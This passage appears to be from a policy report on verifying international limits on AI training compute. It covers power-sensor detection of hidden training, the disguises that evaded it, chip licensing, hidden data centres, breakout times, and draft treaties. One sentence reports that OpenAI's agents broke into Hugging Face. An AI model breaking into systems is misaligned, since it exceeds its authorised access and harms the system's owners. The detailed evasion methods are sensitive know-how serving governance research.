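Shavit described his protocol as a set of open problems, and the hardest is checking the training transcript. He adapted a technique called proof of learning, which lets a model's creator prove that they trained it, but other researchers had already forged transcripts that passed its checks. His protocol must also withstand a stronger opponent, because a developer hiding a forbidden run knows the real transcript and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than the run cost.

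Shavit suggested that inspectors could require every run to start from random weights they can reproduce, so a developer couldn't present one long run as several short ones. Developers could also record a hash of their settings and data before training begins, so they couldn't choose these afterwards to make a false transcript match a snapshot. Neither defence amounts to a proof. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026), a review of 20 mechanisms, still classed training transcripts as plausible but without a working prototype.

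The protocol also needs chips whose records inspectors can trust. According to Ansari, the H100 already has some of the necessary features, including a secret key fixed at manufacture, firmware that the chip checks before starting, and counters that track its operations. But Nvidia designed these features for debugging and for protecting cloud customers from one another, and an owner who has the chip in a laboratory is much harder to defend against. Many older chips lack these features.

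A state could probably open and alter a single chip, but doing so to thousands would be impractical. Ansari considers a backdoor added during design or manufacture a more serious threat, since it would affect every chip in a production run. He proposes requiring that tampering leave marks an inspector can find, which is easier than making a chip nobody can break into.

### Reading a chip's work from its power use

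Sensors outside the chip avoid some of these problems because inspectors can own them and the developer's software can't change their readings. Researchers tested several versions in 2026.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded the current for five seconds at a time while the chip trained and ran 17 open models and did 25 kinds of other work. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training is recognizable mainly because the chip's power use dips when it updates the weights, a step that inference doesn't have.

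They then disguised training as inference in four ways, and tested each disguise against a detector that had learned from the other three. The detector caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% under the fourth. Adding a rule aimed at the dip raised detection under the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

Readings from the chip's own sensors gave similar results. Gargiulo and Kulp report that *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) achieved an average accuracy of 98.2%, but only 42.6% on its hardest case. The readings pass through software that the chip's owner controls, so a dishonest owner could replace them with readings recorded during permitted work.

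Both detectors learned from examples of training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) had described another approach, in which inspectors record a chip's power use during approved work and later look for departures from that pattern. Scher and Thiergart also warned that many simple tests would fail against a developer willing to train about 20% more slowly. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested the approach on one H200 with a very small model. Kimpson's monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training. It also detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

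One false alarm is too little data to estimate a rate. But if the rate it implies were right, 10,000 chips with separate monitors would raise about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would have to ignore single alarms and look for many chips raising alarms at once, as would happen in a large training run.

The approach also depends on an honest recording of the approved work. When Kimpson mixed training into the recording, the monitor could miss hidden training without raising false alarms on permitted work, so inspectors would see no sign that it had failed. They can test a monitor on work they know to be training, but a corrupted monitor sometimes passes. Somebody would therefore have to watch closely while inspectors made the recording.

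A single power meter for the whole building would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. In a large training run, all the chips calculate and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that follows this rhythm as it drifts. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. If inspectors judged each five-minute period separately, that rate would give them about three false alarms a day at each site, so they would need to look at longer periods.

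The best of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the software still caught at least 87% of those runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale tests, this disguise required 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model. By the delay formula given earlier, that would set the developer back three to six months if hardware grows fivefold and algorithms improve threefold a year, so even a meter that a developer can sometimes fool could slow it down.

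These results are promising, but they come from two studies of a single chip model and one simulation. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, and other workloads with a similar rhythm also set off their detector. Power use also can't show what a model is for. It might reveal that the shopping site's chips were training a model, but not whether it was a recommender or a language model.

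### Replaying work and adding up the total

Inspectors need to see the work itself or repeat it to find out what a model is for. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters of chips that both sides trust and guard. The developer would declare all its large training and inference jobs, and the trusted cluster would rerun samples to check whether the declared code and data give the declared results. Power meters would show how much computing the data centre did in total, which should match the sum of the declared jobs.

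Suppose a data centre with 10,000 H100s declares 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of work over 90 days, and its meters show that the chips were busy the whole time. At 40% of their full speed, they would have performed about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The missing 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP could be a secret training run, or the developer's software could have been inefficient and the chips averaged 32.5% of full speed. Inspectors therefore need to know how fast each job ought to run, which Baker and colleagues list among the unsolved problems. They also say that inspectors need tests that detect code and data a developer has designed to pass a partial rerun.

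Another proposal is to tap the network inside the data centre. The taps would copy the data that chips send each other, and the inspectors' equipment would compare it with the work the developer declared. This would give far more detail than a power meter. It would also expose more of the developer's secrets, and the strongest versions would require new hardware beside the chips.

### Chips that refuse forbidden work

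Regulators could instead build the limit into the hardware, for example by restricting how fast chips can communicate outside a small approved group. Chips in a large training run exchange data constantly, whereas copies of a finished model can serve customers separately. Ansari describes a proposal to cap traffic between groups at 1 gigabyte a second, but notes that no existing chip enforces such a cap.

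New training methods may make the cap useless. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. In one project, the sites exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 10-billion-parameter model take up 20 gigabytes, which would cross a capped link in 20 seconds. Nobody yet knows whether these methods work for the largest models. A tighter cap might block these methods, but it would also hinder scientific computing, and Ansari found no analysis of where to set it.

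A chip could also require a licence to keep working. James Petrie's design, described by Ansari, spreads thousands of small circuits across the chip, each with an allowance of computing that shrinks with use. When the allowance runs out, the circuits disable the chip until a regulator sends a new signed licence. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors. A milder version would slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal speed.

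A licence of this kind limits how much a chip computes, but regulators would need another method to learn what it computes. It also gives whoever issues the licences power over foreign data centres, as Foster's planned licensing bill would. Petrie and others have proposed requiring approval from most or all of a group of governments, but nobody has worked out the details.

Chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, by an estimate Ansari cites, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began at the end of 2026, the features would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

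### What inspectors could use now

In April 2026, Ansari rated how close each method was to being ready for use. "Near-term" methods need engineering but no basic research, while those that "need research" have no working prototype. He based the ratings on a review of published work and did no tests of his own.

| Method | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Usable now | Leave out chips that developers own themselves |
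| On-site inspection | Usable now | Takes many people and is not continuous |
| Software that tells training from other work | Usable with honest owners, near-term with dishonest ones | Disguised training |
| Power monitoring | Usable now for spotting large clusters, near-term for identifying AI work | Other work with similar power use |
| Limits on cluster size | Near-term outside the chip, speculative inside it | Training that needs little communication |
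| Signed reports from the chip about its work | Need research | Not ready for runs on many chips |
| Training transcripts | Need research | Forgery |
| Operation counters and off-switches on the chip | Need research | Physical attacks and slow deployment |
| Training that several governments must approve by digital signature | Speculative | No prototype |

The power experiments came out after this review. They support the near-term rating for single chips, but the evidence for whole data centres still comes only from simulations.

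For export controls, Avellar and Grunewald found only two ways to check how chips are used that could be working within about a year. One is to check whether a customer's stated use for the chips fits its line of business. A small biology laboratory that orders thousands of chips would look suspicious, but a front company with a plausible business would pass, so they rate this method's effectiveness as low. The other is to audit cloud companies by calculating each customer's total FLOP and checking it against billing records. They rate this method's effectiveness as medium. It would work for a limit on total FLOP if cloud companies shared information about customers who split their work among them.

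Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features on the chip, network taps, and external sensors combined with reruns. The other three rely on people: programmes for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. They think a determined state could probably get round the technical layers until research makes substantial progress, whereas the layers that rely on people need little preparation. How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

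Using several layers of checks helps a great deal if they fail independently. Three layers that each miss 30% of violations would together miss only 2.7%. But a government that hid a training run in a secret military site with a few trusted staff might defeat several layers at once, and the combined miss rate would then be much higher.

### Reinforcement learning and trade secrets

The difference between training and inference is also becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the developer adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that succeeded. Making the attempts is inference, so a data centre could spend much of a training run doing work that looks like serving customers. Gargiulo and Kulp didn't test this kind of training, and neither did Kimpson. Reinforcement learning also weakens one of Shavit's defences, because a developer can't record a hash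 of training data that the model has yet to produce. A model can also perform better when it does more computing per question, which a limit on training doesn't cover.

Developers will resist any inspection that exposes their models or data. Shavit proposes giving inspectors only hashes at first. The developer would later load the real transcript onto the trusted cluster, which has no connection to the outside world and would report only whether the checks passed. Owners who don't want inspectors in their data centres could remove any storage from the selected chips and send them to a neutral site.

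Power probes seem less intrusive, but Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used similar physical signals to recover a model's design and weights. A meter that slowly samples the whole building's power use would reveal much less, which is another reason to prefer it where it works.

### Hidden data centres

All these methods assume that inspectors know where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares monitoring known data centres, tracking new chips and finding hidden data centres. It concludes that finding hidden data centres would become unworkable first as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls. Inspectors can cut the power to a building they control, and only a few factories make new chips, but small data centres look like many other buildings.

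Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s), mostly by their cooling equipment. Epoch AI used satellite pictures, permits and company documents to locate sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It looked only for large sites, so a full search would find more. It also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners.

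If every new chip went into a registry, states would need to search for hidden chips only once, when an agreement began. A developer could still divide a training run among several small sites or cloud companies, keeping each part too small to attract attention. Ansari cites a calculation that a developer could split the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, into 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP each. Communication between the sites would be slower, and the cloud companies could detect the split only by comparing records.

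A hidden site with 10,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed could match GPT-4's estimated training compute in about two months. Matching Grok 4's would take four years, so for now a site that small could not secretly train a frontier model. But if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after two years of that progress the same site could train a model as capable as Grok 4 in a little over five months.

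## Agreements that would limit the leaders too

American export controls do not limit the size of the models that American developers can train at home. A mutual limit would apply to those developers too. Every government that joined would accept the same cap on compute and the same inspections, and export controls would apply to the countries that stayed out. A Chinese laboratory could then buy chips if its government had joined and kept to the rules.

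Great powers have accepted arms limits below what they already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. Under the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union each had to give up more than 4,000 nuclear warheads. Inspectors could count ships and missiles, but to verify a limit on AI training they would also need to know what the chips are doing.

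### The draft treaty of November 2025

The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting progress towards superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The halt would last until people knew how to build such systems safely, which might take decades.

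The draft sorts training runs by size:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval in advance, then monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Forbidden |

The upper limit is about a third of the compute DeepSeek used to train V3 in 2024, and one five-hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4. An operation on 8-bit numbers counts as a full operation, so developers couldn't fit more operations under the limit by using shorter numbers, as they can under the American measure of chip power.

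For a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to hand over its training code, let officials examine its data under supervision, and use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the data centre, would have to approve the run in writing before it started. Companies could keep running their existing models, because the draft mainly restricts training.

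Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. The limit equals about 253,000 TPP (total processing performance). The November 2026 export rule lets a foreign data centre provide Chinese companies with about 47 times that much computing power before its supplier needs a licence.

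Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. They would then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their current owners. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger site and use it over the internet. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

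An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. Below it, a technical body would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. Its director-general could change a threshold at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council agreed to it. Taiwan, which makes most AI chips, would probably not be a member. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections in Taiwan, which is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts inspections under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

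Members could normally buy AI chips from one another but would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. Even members would need the council's consent to buy chipmaking equipment, because a country could otherwise join, build factories and leave. Non-members could still rent chips in monitored data centres, although members could end that access too, according to the draft's commentary.

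### The ban on research

A limit on compute weakens as training methods improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after three years 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, which is more than GPT-4's training is estimated to have used. A single discovery can also bring several years' worth of ordinary improvement at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

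The draft therefore restricts research as well as training. The restrictions cover research on better methods for training general-purpose models, more efficient AI chips, and ways of spreading a training run over many small sites. Research on narrow uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough to follow. They concede that a handful of people working on a new approach with ordinary computers might escape notice.

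In the United States, such a ban would face a constitutional challenge. The nearest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even someone outside the government. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that violates the right to free speech. It might have done so in 1979, when the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an explanation of how the hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case.

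### Too strict in one place, too lax in another

By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of them are ordinary commercial products. The draft would ban new models of that size even without evidence that they are dangerous. Scher and colleagues argue that the limit needs a wide margin because nobody can predict at what scale a dangerous capability will appear. How wide the margin should be depends on how likely one thinks a disaster is. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the limit, but a government that put the chance at one in 10,000 would want a much higher limit or none at all.

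The rules on running existing models may be too loose. Scher and colleagues wrote that running the models of August 2025 did not seem likely to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, because they were not capable enough. They also warned that once running a model could cause a catastrophe, limits on training would no longer be enough, and inspectors would need more intrusive checks on inference. Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in was not a catastrophe, but the draft's limits on training would not have shut those agents down.

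The inspection rules are weakest for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. If a member suspects that another is hiding a data centre, it can ask for a challenge inspection, and the suspected country must let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the executive council has to approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block any inspection of its own territory. The inspected country also has to accept the individual inspectors. The draft therefore gives neither country a right to enter a suspicious building in the other, though both remain free to use spies and satellites, and a refusal would itself arouse suspicion.

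Under the draft, members would respond to violations first with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then disrupt the offending project. The same measures would apply to countries that never signed. Sanctions might well persuade a small country that depends on imported chips. They would be much less persuasive between the United States and China, and a physical attack by one on the other's data centres could start a war. If either cheated, the other would most likely stop complying too.

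Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that a government could use central control of chips and a list of researchers to oppress people. They answer that the present course is worse, because a few people in one company could end up controlling a superintelligence.

### What inspectors can fall back on

Koopmanschap and Barten compared this draft treaty with seven other proposals. They expect the search for hidden data centres to be the first part of enforcement to fail, but most of the eight proposals concentrate on monitoring known ones. Only this draft would gather chips into monitored sites, and only three of the eight include export controls on AI chips. If monitoring fails, the last resort is to cut a data centre's power or stop chip production, but neither would affect chips that nobody had found.

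The draft also sets its limit far below what outsiders can reliably detect. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find sites with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Suppose a country hid 1,000 H100s and ran them at the speed the draft assumes, half their maximum 8-bit speed. They would pass the forbidden 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days and match GPT-4's estimated training compute in under eight months, but would take 16 years to match Grok 4's. A hidden site of this size could easily violate the agreement, but it wouldn't catch up to the leaders as long as the research ban kept algorithms from improving.

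Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, not legal or political obstacles. This omission matters most for their last resort, cutting the power. That works well against a company that cheats while its government cooperates, but not against a government that leaves the agreement, because its own police control the building.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a party that quits an agreement would need to exceed its limit. At the speed assumed above, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a party with *N* of them would pass the draft's upper limit after

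10²⁴ ÷ (*N* × 10¹⁵) = 10⁹ ÷ *N* seconds

Suppose a government has 100,000 H100s in a monitored data centre and expels the inspectors. It would pass the limit in just under three hours. A training run as large as Grok 4's needs 500 times as much computation and would take 58 days.

| H100s | Time to pass 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | About 1,000 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 16 years |
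| 10,000 | 28 hours | 19 months |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 58 days |
| 700,000 | 24 minutes | 8 days |

The last row roughly matches the computing power of the data centre that Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana. These times are short partly because the assumed speed is 2.5 times the one used for hidden data centres in the previous section. The quitter would also need time to connect its chips and prepare its data, though it could do much of that before leaving.

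Other members would care more about how soon a country that quit could build something dangerous than about its passing 10²⁴ FLOP, which harms nobody by itself. Scher and colleagues therefore use "breakout" to mean the time needed to create superintelligence. Nobody knows how much compute that would take. If it took 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4, a country that pooled 5 million H100s could do it in under four months, provided it knew how.

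Members could lengthen the breakout time by keeping fewer chips, so the draft lets the council cap annual chip production. If members destroyed both the existing chips and the factories, a member that quit might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give the others plenty of time to react. Scher and colleagues decided against this because the world would lose the useful services that AI chips provide.

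### Plan A and the problem of growing compute

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which also made the proposals discussed earlier for slowing American companies, published *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A". In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 while letting compute keep growing. The group recommends the plan but doesn't predict that it will happen. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would slow research, make laboratories more open about their work and spread power among more companies and countries.

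*AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes an agreement that would begin with the United States and China and eventually include every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain. Each country would regulate its own companies, with no global regulator, while the other countries checked what those companies were doing. Tradable permits would cap compute. The first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and checks would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

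The plan relies on an estimate that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the scenario, similarly puts the share of existing chips that governments could trace at 98.5%. Even 1% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips is about 200,000 chips, which could match Grok 4's training run in a month if they were all H100s and someone brought them together.

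How much such a secret project would matter depends on whether the declared projects keep improving. They would under Plan A, which predicts that a project using smuggled chips could not keep up. Under the draft treaty, the declared projects would stop improving, so a secret one could eventually overtake them.

The drawback of Plan A is that its collapse would be more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that if the agreement failed after years of growth in compute, the race to superintelligence would be much faster than if nobody had signed. In the example above, a country with 5 million H100s needed nearly four months, but it would need 12 days if its stock grew tenfold under the agreement. Forethought thinks the added danger depends on what would have happened without the agreement. A faster race adds little danger if the present one is already 99% likely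 to end in extinction, but it could add a great deal if that risk is 10% and a shortage of chips would otherwise keep AI from improving itself very quickly.

The plan would make the growth reversible by letting each side destroy the computing power that the other had added since the agreement began. Each side could hold a remote off-switch for the other's new chips, or both could build their new data centres in third countries, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war. The United States might build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada. If this worked, the country in the example would return to its original 5 million H100s and a breakout time of nearly four months. But no chip has an off-switch that a determined government couldn't remove. Each side would also have to trust the other not to use its off-switch during an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan.

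Critics also doubt that the two governments could run the agreement. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a forum reply, calls the plan half a deal because it explains how to make compute visible but gives no procedure for deciding what to allow. The draft treaty has one, but it gives each side a veto, so either can block a change the other thinks urgent.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that an American president can't simply order all this. Companies own the data centres, Congress controls the money, courts would hear property and constitutional claims, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. The same objection applies to the draft treaty, which expects Washington to reorganise private clusters within 120 days.

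### Chips in exchange for regulation

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a bargain closer to the present export controls. Each country would regulate its own AI developers, with stricter rules for those that use more compute. The rules could include risk assessments, approval before training, and reports on how data centres are used. An International AI Agency would certify and monitor these national systems. Under a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country without a certified system could not import advanced chips.

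Belfield's plan would tie access to chips to a government's rules for its developers, which are a much better guide to how careful those developers are than their nationality. But the plan works best against countries that need to import chips. China imports many of its chips but also makes some, so it would have less to lose than Malaysia. Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs together, in a public-private partnership. China would be unlikely to accept that as an equal limit.

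| | Who is bound | What is capped | Who inspects | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | The United States, China and every country that joins | Training runs, unmonitored clusters and some research | A joint technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | Diplomacy and sanctions, then possible disruption of the project |
| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | The United States and China first, then other countries important to AI | Compute, through tradable permits | Governments check one another | If the agreement collapses, each side can destroy the other's newer chips |
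| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Countries that want to import advanced chips | No single amount; rules tighten as compute rises | An International AI Agency | The country loses access to imported chips |

### What governments have agreed

As of 4 December 2026, no agreement between the United States and China limited anyone's compute or let either country inspect the other's chips. Their talks have covered accidents and military use.

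After a three-day summit in Washington in September, the United States and China said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it led China by at least a year. An incident channel could still be useful, since a government that sees another country's AI agents attacking its networks needs to know quickly whether the attack is deliberate.

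Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved when AI is used in major military decisions. China's state news agency reported that Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. Neither account explains how anyone would check compliance with the agreement, and a rule about how weapons are used doesn't restrict training models. Bessent added that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

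The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a breakthrough. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese account mentioned AI chips.

Both governments have also endorsed non-binding guidelines that advise against creating new bodies to regulate AI. The draft treaty's technical body and Belfield's agency would both be new bodies of that kind. Eastland reports in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* that all the G20 countries, including China and Russia, backed these American guidelines, called the Carolina Principles, a few weeks before the September summit. G20 leaders are due to adopt them in Miami on 14 and 15 December, when Trump and Xi are also expected to meet.

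Public appeals have gone further than governments. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Another open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed in July 2026, but neither document binds a government.

Scher and colleagues expect any agreement to grow in stages, starting with openness and confidence-building measures. The incident channel could be an early stage. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group makes a similar point about trade in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. He says that starting with fairly easy issues, such as farm goods, can build trust, and that AI and chip controls are much harder to settle.

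### Export controls as a bargaining chip

Export controls give the United States something to offer. China is short of advanced chips, so it could accept a cap on training and visits from inspectors in exchange for permission to buy them. In the draft treaty and in Belfield's plan, access to chips is the main reward for joining. Washington has already eased chip controls in exchange for other things, as it did with the H20 during the rare-earth dispute of 2025.

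A Chinese government that expects to stay behind also has more reason to accept an equal limit, since the limit would stop the United States from pulling further ahead. If export controls lengthen the American lead, they may therefore make China more willing to agree, but they may also make the United States less willing. Trump said in September that he would rather not open up American AI to China because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other".

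One argument against the controls is that they damage trust. The United States announced its rule on rented chips days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the week of the meeting. Analysts told CNA that Beijing was prepared to answer further restrictions in kind. A government that sees the controls as an attempt to hold it back may expect inspectors to have the same aim and to look for weaknesses or military secrets. But the controls have not ended the talks. Xi gave Trump a rare airport welcome that week, and his government promised more cooperation on AI.

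Export controls also make an agreement harder to verify. An agreement like the draft treaty would require China to declare chips smuggled into the country, which would reveal who had bought them and how. Unless the United States promised not to punish those buyers or take the chips away, China would have a strong reason not to declare them, and smuggled chips left off the register are the hardest for inspectors to find. If the controls also speed up the growth of China's own chip industry, more of the world's chips will come from factories that the United States can't influence.

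To use its chip controls as leverage, the United States would also have to offer to relax them in return for limits on AI development. It has never made China that offer, so nobody knows what China would accept. Trump told Fox News in November that he might allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. That would give up the leverage without getting any limit in return. The AI Overwatch Act, if it passes, would make the restriction firmer, but while in force it would also stop the president from offering Blackwell chips in a negotiation. The act could keep the restriction and still make an offer if it included a clause allowing sales to any country that accepted a limit on AI training and inspections to verify it.
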